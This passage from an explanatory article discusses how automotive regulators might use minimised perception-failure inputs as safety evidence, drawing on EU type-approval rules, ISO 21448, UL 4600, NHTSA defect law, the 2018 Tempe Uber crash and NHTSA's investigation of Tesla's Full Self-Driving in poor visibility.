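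The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, but the regulation gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. By the 3/n rule, supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each driving 12 hours a day, would need almost seven years to cover those hours, so in practice an authority has to rely on other evidence when it approves a new vehicle.

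Much of that evidence is in a documentation package, which describes the operational design domain, the safety concept, the scenarios the manufacturer tested and the results. The authority makes spot checks and requests tests on a track and in real traffic. The most sensitive hazard analysis can stay at the manufacturer's premises, where the authority may inspect it. A minimised failure would probably belong with that analysis.

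In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The government must also issue safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It plans to open the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

The US has no federal approval step for automated driving systems. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA can act if a vehicle turns out to have a safety defect. California requires a permit before a company deploys driverless cars. Under its long-standing rules, applicants summarise their testing and explain what caused each significant collision and what they did about it. In 2025 the state proposed a revision that would also require a safety case.

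None of these regimes appears to ask for reduced inputs. The EU provisions on documentation, simulation and reporting do not mention them. The closest term is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which adds requirements for automated valet parking. Testers place the "smallest relevant object" in the car's path, for example behind a curve or on a ramp, and the car has to stop for it. The manufacturer specifies this object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. It sets a lower limit for correct detection and does not involve removing parts of a failing input.

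### When one failure contradicts a requirement

Some requirements concern the vehicle's overall risk, while others apply to every case of a certain kind. A single failure can show a breach of only the second type.

The EU regulation contains both a comparative requirement and specific performance requirements. The requirement on unreasonable risk is comparative, so a vehicle could occasionally fail to detect a pedestrian and still meet it if human drivers do worse. But it also requires the vehicle, at speeds up to 60 km/h, to avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it at no more than 5 km/h. If an obstruction hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

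Suppose a reduced scenario contains only a car travelling at 40 km/h, a fully visible pedestrian crossing at 4 km/h and a parked van behind them. If the car hits the pedestrian, it breaks the requirement, and the authority doesn't need to know how often this happens. The regulation allows the manufacturer to argue for different parameters, but it would have to document and justify them.

The failure has to involve the whole vehicle. An image in which the camera model misses a pedestrian does not show that the car would hit them, because the LiDAR might detect them, or the camera model might detect them a moment later.

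An authority can also stage a reduced scenario more easily on a test track, since a dummy pedestrian and a parked van are easier to set up than a street with 20 road users. The EU rules already direct authorities to check scenarios that are critical for detection, such as those with an object that is difficult to detect. A track test would also settle whether the failure was real or a product of the simulator.

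Engineers who submit a minimised failure to an EU authority need to be careful with the word "failure", because the regulation reserves it for the effects of a hardware or software fault. Its "failure scenarios" therefore involve faults such as a broken sensor. If a working perception model misses a pedestrian, the regulation calls this a functional insufficiency, and the scene would normally count as a "critical scenario".

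### Documenting a triggering condition

The idea of a functional insufficiency comes from ISO 21448, the international standard for hazards that arise without any component breaking. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazardous** | The van scene after engineers find the failure | The van scene before anyone finds it |
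| **Not hazardous** | The van scene after a successful repair | Scenes that nobody has tested but the car would handle |

Manufacturers have to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable. Finding a failure moves one scenario from unknown to known, and repairing it makes the scenario safe. Minimising the failures that engineers have found does not reduce the uncertainty about how many hazardous scenarios remain undiscovered.

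Reduction is more useful for identifying the triggering condition. In the street example, the van behind the pedestrian is the triggering condition, the model's inability to separate the two is the insufficiency, and the car's failure to brake is the hazardous behaviour. An engineer can remove the houses, the parked cars and the tree to show that none of them is needed to cause the failure.

However, a triggering condition has to be something that can occur on a road, such as a van directly behind the pedestrian. A list of image patches doesn't qualify. A reduction that leaves grey rectangles and a few scattered pixels would be hard to use, because the image is unrealistic and nobody could look for the same condition in traffic. Reductions that remove whole objects are better suited to ISO 21448.

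Engineers also have to find out how broad the condition is, for example whether it includes all vans or only white ones. Rules like those Kim and colleagues learned for SqueezeDet are closer to what a hazard analysis needs than a single reduced scene is.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, extends this work to the data used to train and test a model. After finding the van failure, engineers might check how many training images show a person in front of a large, pale vehicle. If very few do, collecting more could fix the problem. The test data may have the same gap, which would explain why the manufacturer's earlier tests didn't reveal the failure.

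### Challenging a claim in a safety case

Under UL 4600, the voluntary standard for autonomous products, manufacturers choose indicators, each with a threshold, for the claims in their safety case. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the manufacturer has to reconsider the claim.

A minimised failure can have the same effect, depending on what the manufacturer has claimed. The claims below are invented.

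| Claim | Does one valid minimised failure disprove it? |
|---|---|
| The model detects every fully visible pedestrian within 30 metres in daylight | Yes |
| The model misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 such pedestrians | No, because one failure has no rate |
| If the camera model misses a pedestrian, the LiDAR model detects them | Only if the test included matching LiDAR data |
| The hazard analysis lists every known triggering condition involving parked vehicles | Yes, if the engineers knew about this one and left it out |

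An absolute claim such as the first is risky for a manufacturer, since any perception model will probably miss someone eventually. Most manufacturers would choose something like the second, and a challenger would then need a random sample as well as a failing case.

A manufacturer can respond to a counterexample by repairing the model, adding another sensor that detects the pedestrian, or weakening the claim and showing that the vehicle is still safe enough. It can also exclude the condition from the operational design domain, but the EU rules limit this by requiring the vehicle to recognise when it is outside its domain and respond. A company could exclude heavy fog if its cars can detect fog. Excluding streets where pedestrians walk in front of vans would make little sense, since a car that could recognise this situation would already have detected the pedestrian.

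The manufacturer might also object that the reduced input is not valid. This is a legitimate defence if the engineers deleted parts of an image, but it doesn't apply to the original recording. If the model missed a real pedestrian on a real street, the manufacturer's claim is false no matter how the input was later reduced. The original recording is therefore stronger evidence against the claim than the reduced input, which mainly helps people understand what went wrong.

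### Showing that engineers investigate and repair failures

Manufacturers can use minimised failures to support their own case. The EU regulation requires them to have a documented process for testing, failure tracking, remedy and release, with periodic independent audits. They must also report every year that they have adequately addressed any significant new safety problem, and explain how.

A file for the van failure could contain the original recording, the reduced scene, the suspected cause, the change to the model and the results before and after it. An auditor could follow the company's reasoning more easily from this file than from a statement that it had retrained the model. The auditor could also ask for a test with a different van or pedestrian to check whether the repair worked beyond one scene.

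A file of investigated minimised failures is evidence about how a company works. A company with 50 thorough investigations probably has better engineers than one with none, but its vehicles might still fail more often.

### When the authority has to show a defect

Under US law, a manufacturer must recall vehicles that have a safety defect. If the manufacturer disputes the defect, NHTSA may have to prove it in court. In a 1975 case about truck wheels made for General Motors, an appeals court held that a component is defective if it fails in a significant number of vehicles in normal use. "Significant" meant more than a trivial number, and the court considered the component's importance for safety.

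A minimised failure can support a case based on several crashes, although a single one does not establish a significant number of failures. If nine crashes with different vehicles, roads and weather all reduce to the same combination, NHTSA can argue that they have one cause. Without that evidence, a company could describe them as unrelated accidents.

The authority can also generalise more easily from a software failure than from a cracked wheel. The wheel may be the only faulty one in its batch, but every car with the same sensors and software version has the same perception model. If a failure occurs reliably on one copy, it should occur on the others when they receive the same input. The dispute is then mostly about how often cars meet that situation and how much harm follows.

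Authorities would first have to obtain the sensor data. The EU regulation requires vehicles to record events such as collisions, emergency manoeuvres and system failures. For each event, the record contains the reason, date, time, position and software version, but the regulation does not list raw camera images or LiDAR scans among the required data. An engineer could not minimise a perception failure from this record alone. The authority can ask for the data behind a manufacturer's report, but there may be nothing to minimise if the company did not save the sensor recording.

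The US relies partly on crash reports from companies. In 2026 NHTSA sought approval to keep collecting them for three more years, with streamlined requirements focused on critical safety information. The reports consist largely of set categories and a written account of the crash.

### The Tempe crash

Uber's crash in Tempe is still one of the best-documented perception failures on a public road. On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk, when the test car hit and killed her. The NTSB reconstructed what the software had done from data stored by the car:

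| Time before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 seconds | Detected her by LiDAR and classified her as an unknown object that was not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 seconds | Switched between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 seconds | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 seconds | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
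| 1.2 seconds | Classified her as a bicycle fully in the lane and recognised an emergency |
| 0.2 seconds | Warned the operator and began to slow down |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her. Each reclassification discarded her earlier positions, so the software repeatedly lost track of her movement towards the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that Uber had not designed the system to consider pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Concerned about false alarms, Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, which explains the gap between 1.2 and 0.2 seconds.

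The investigators used logs, design information and interviews, not input minimisation. The logs already showed how the classifications had changed, and Uber's engineers could explain the rules that the software followed. Minimising the input would have added little to the explanation of the crash.

Delta debugging might even have missed the most important cause, because it only deletes things and this failure depended partly on the absence of a crosswalk. If an engineer had deleted the street lights, the trees and the other lanes, the system would probably still have failed with only a woman and a bicycle left on an empty road. The engineer would have had to add a crosswalk to discover that the software treated people differently when they crossed outside one.

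Before the crash, however, the same reduced scenario would have shown that the car could fail to predict the path of a person pushing a bicycle across an ordinary road, with no unusual traffic or weather. A regulator would not have needed a precise estimate of frequency to be concerned, since people often cross roads away from crosswalks. Arizona did not require Uber to submit any such evidence.

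After the crash, Uber changed the software and replayed the event in simulation. The new version detected Herzberg 88 metres away, classified her correctly and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This was good evidence that the repair worked, but only for that case.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and weak state oversight among the contributing factors. A reduced sensor input is irrelevant to all of these. The NTSB cannot order recalls, but it recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and that NHTSA evaluate those assessments.

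### Tesla's crashes in poor visibility

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility in October 2024, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of them killed a pedestrian. The investigation initially covered about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA wanted to know whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately, whether there had been similar crashes, and what effect Tesla's software updates had.

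In March 2026, after nine known crashes, the agency began an engineering analysis, the more intensive stage that comes before it can press for a recall. This does not mean the agency has found a defect. The evidence was a recurring pattern of lost or undetected vehicles in similar conditions, rather than a failure rate.

Reducing the image object by object would suit these crashes poorly, because glare affects much of the image and has no outline that an engineer can cut around. Replacing the washed-out area with a clear view would produce a different scene, just as changing the weather did in the simulator. An engineer could instead reduce the glare in steps and record the level at which the model begins to detect the vehicle ahead. That level would describe the triggering condition better than a 1-minimal image would.

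Shortening the recordings might help more. The first frame in which the system lost the vehicle ahead would show how much time the driver had to react. Tesla or NHTSA could also run the shortened recordings on newer software to see whether an update had fixed the problem, one of the questions NHTSA set out to answer.

However, minimising the nine known crashes would not reveal any that were missing from Tesla's data.

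### Tests built from crash records

Crash records can also serve as a starting point for new tests. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, used NHTSA's records of crashes involving automated driving systems. Their method works in almost the opposite direction from minimisation, because it starts with a short description and adds the details that a simulator needs:

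1. Sort the crashes by road type, the movements of both vehicles and whether there were roadworks.
2. Have a language model rewrite the description of a crash, leaving out details such as the place and time.
3. Have the model turn the result into a scenario with specific speeds, distances and movements.
4. Run the scenario and adjust it, for example to bring the vehicles closer together.

They applied this to a simple driving policy in a simulator and report that it revealed failures using at most 20 scenarios. The tests examined how the car responds to other vehicles, not whether a perception model detects them.

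The public records are also incomplete, as the descriptions of 384 of the study's 2,295 crashes were redacted. After Parashar and Fan also excluded movements that were hard to reproduce in their simulator, such as reversing, only 235 crashes remained, 214 of them at intersections. That share partly reflects the filtering, so it does not mean that nine in ten such crashes happen at intersections.

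The generated scenarios are not reconstructions of the original crashes. If a crash was unsuitable, for example because another driver ran into the back of the automated car, the language model replaced it with a plausible alternative. A failure in a generated scenario is a new failure of the system under test and can't show why the original car crashed. To find that out, an investigator would need that car's sensor data and software.

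### Should regulators require reduced failures?

The best argument for requiring minimised failures is that an authority can reproduce them. Anyone with the right software can rerun a failing input, whereas a crash happens once and witnesses may disagree about it. Few authorities have that software, though, and manufacturers are unlikely to hand it over. Authorities could instead run the tests at the manufacturer's premises, where EU authorities already inspect confidential analyses, or send inputs to a copy of the model that returns only its object list.

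Reduced failures are also easier to check. An inspector can examine a scene with a pedestrian and a van in a few minutes, while a full recording might contain hundreds of objects. The inspector can easily confirm that the system fails on the reduced scene. Confirming that it fails for the same reason as in the original takes more work, including removing the van from the full scene and repeating some of the reduction steps.

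Minimised failures are small, which makes them easier to share with suppliers, other authorities and researchers. Removing bystanders and number plates may also avoid privacy problems. A manufacturer could still object that a small failing scene reveals a weakness someone might exploit, which is a reason to limit who receives it before the weakness is fixed.

The most serious objection is that manufacturers could choose what to disclose. A manufacturer with 200 failures might submit the five that look least alarming. It could also reduce the same failure several times with different starting orders and submit the version that seems least likely to occur on a road. To prevent this, an authority could ask for a numbered list of all known failures and choose some at random for the manufacturer to reduce. This would not reveal failures the company left off the list, but audits and penalties could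 discourage omissions. The UK Act makes it an offence for companies to withhold certain information relevant to safety.

A duty to report failures might also lead companies to search for them less. If one company searches thoroughly and finds 200 failures while another barely searches and finds three, the first may appear less safe. Regulators can avoid rewarding the second company by asking how each one searched and by running some searches of their own.

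Manufacturers might also tune their models to the submitted cases, retraining a model until it passes every case on the authority's list without making it much better elsewhere. The authority can keep its own variants secret, use each one only a few times and compare the results with those on a new random sample. If the model passes 95% of the published cases but only 60% of the secret variants, tuning is the likely explanation.

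The final objection is that reduction removes the context a regulator needs to judge exposure and severity, so the reduced input should accompany the original recording and never replace it. The EU regulation lends some support to this, since manufacturers should tell the authority about any pre-processing of data from vehicles in service, and removing most of a recording is substantial pre-processing.

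Requiring a minimised input for every failure would be hard to justify. For most failures, an authority can learn what it needs from the original recording, and there is still too little published experience with minimising perception inputs to set a standard. It would be more reasonable to request a minimised input when a serious failure has no clear cause, or when a manufacturer claims that several crashes are unrelated.

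### What a submission would need

No authority appears to have published a format for submitting minimised failures. The table lists what a submission would probably need to contain for someone outside the company to assess it. The details for the van example are invented.

| Item | Example | What the authority can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Original input | The full camera and LiDAR recording, with the sensors' positions and settings | Check that the failure occurred before anyone edited the data |
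| Oracle | A miss means no pedestrian box with an IoU above 0.5 for ten frames in a row | Decide whether the failure matters and try another threshold |
| Reduction log | All 16 tests, their results, the order of deletions and the tool that filled the gaps | Repeat selected steps and find elements that remain only because a test was unresolved |
| Reproduction rate | 27 of 30 runs for the original and 30 of 30 for the reduced version | Judge whether the failure is reliable and whether the reduction changed it |
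| Software version | The versions of the perception model, the driving software and the simulator | Identify the affected vehicles and check the repair against the right version |
| Estimated exposure | Four encounters with a pedestrian in front of a van per 1,000 km, from a random sample of drives | Estimate how often the failure could occur |

Some of these items already have a basis in the EU rules. Manufacturers that use simulation must store the version of the tools that produced any results they submit for certification and link those results to the simulation settings. If a simulation includes random variation, they have to measure it and be able to repeat a run exactly. An authority could apply the same standards to a reduction performed in a simulator without new legislation.

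A submission should also explain how the engineers found the failure and how many others they found in the same search. Without this, an authority can't tell whether the failure came from ordinary driving or from a million attempts to break the model.

Exposure will often be the hardest item to estimate, and it is easy to misread. Suppose a fleet drives one million kilometres a week and its cars meet a pedestrian in front of a van four times per 1,000 km, or 4,000 times a week. If the model misses 1% of these pedestrians, it would miss 40 a week; if it misses 20%, it would miss 800. Only a random sample of such encounters can show which percentage is closer to the true rate.
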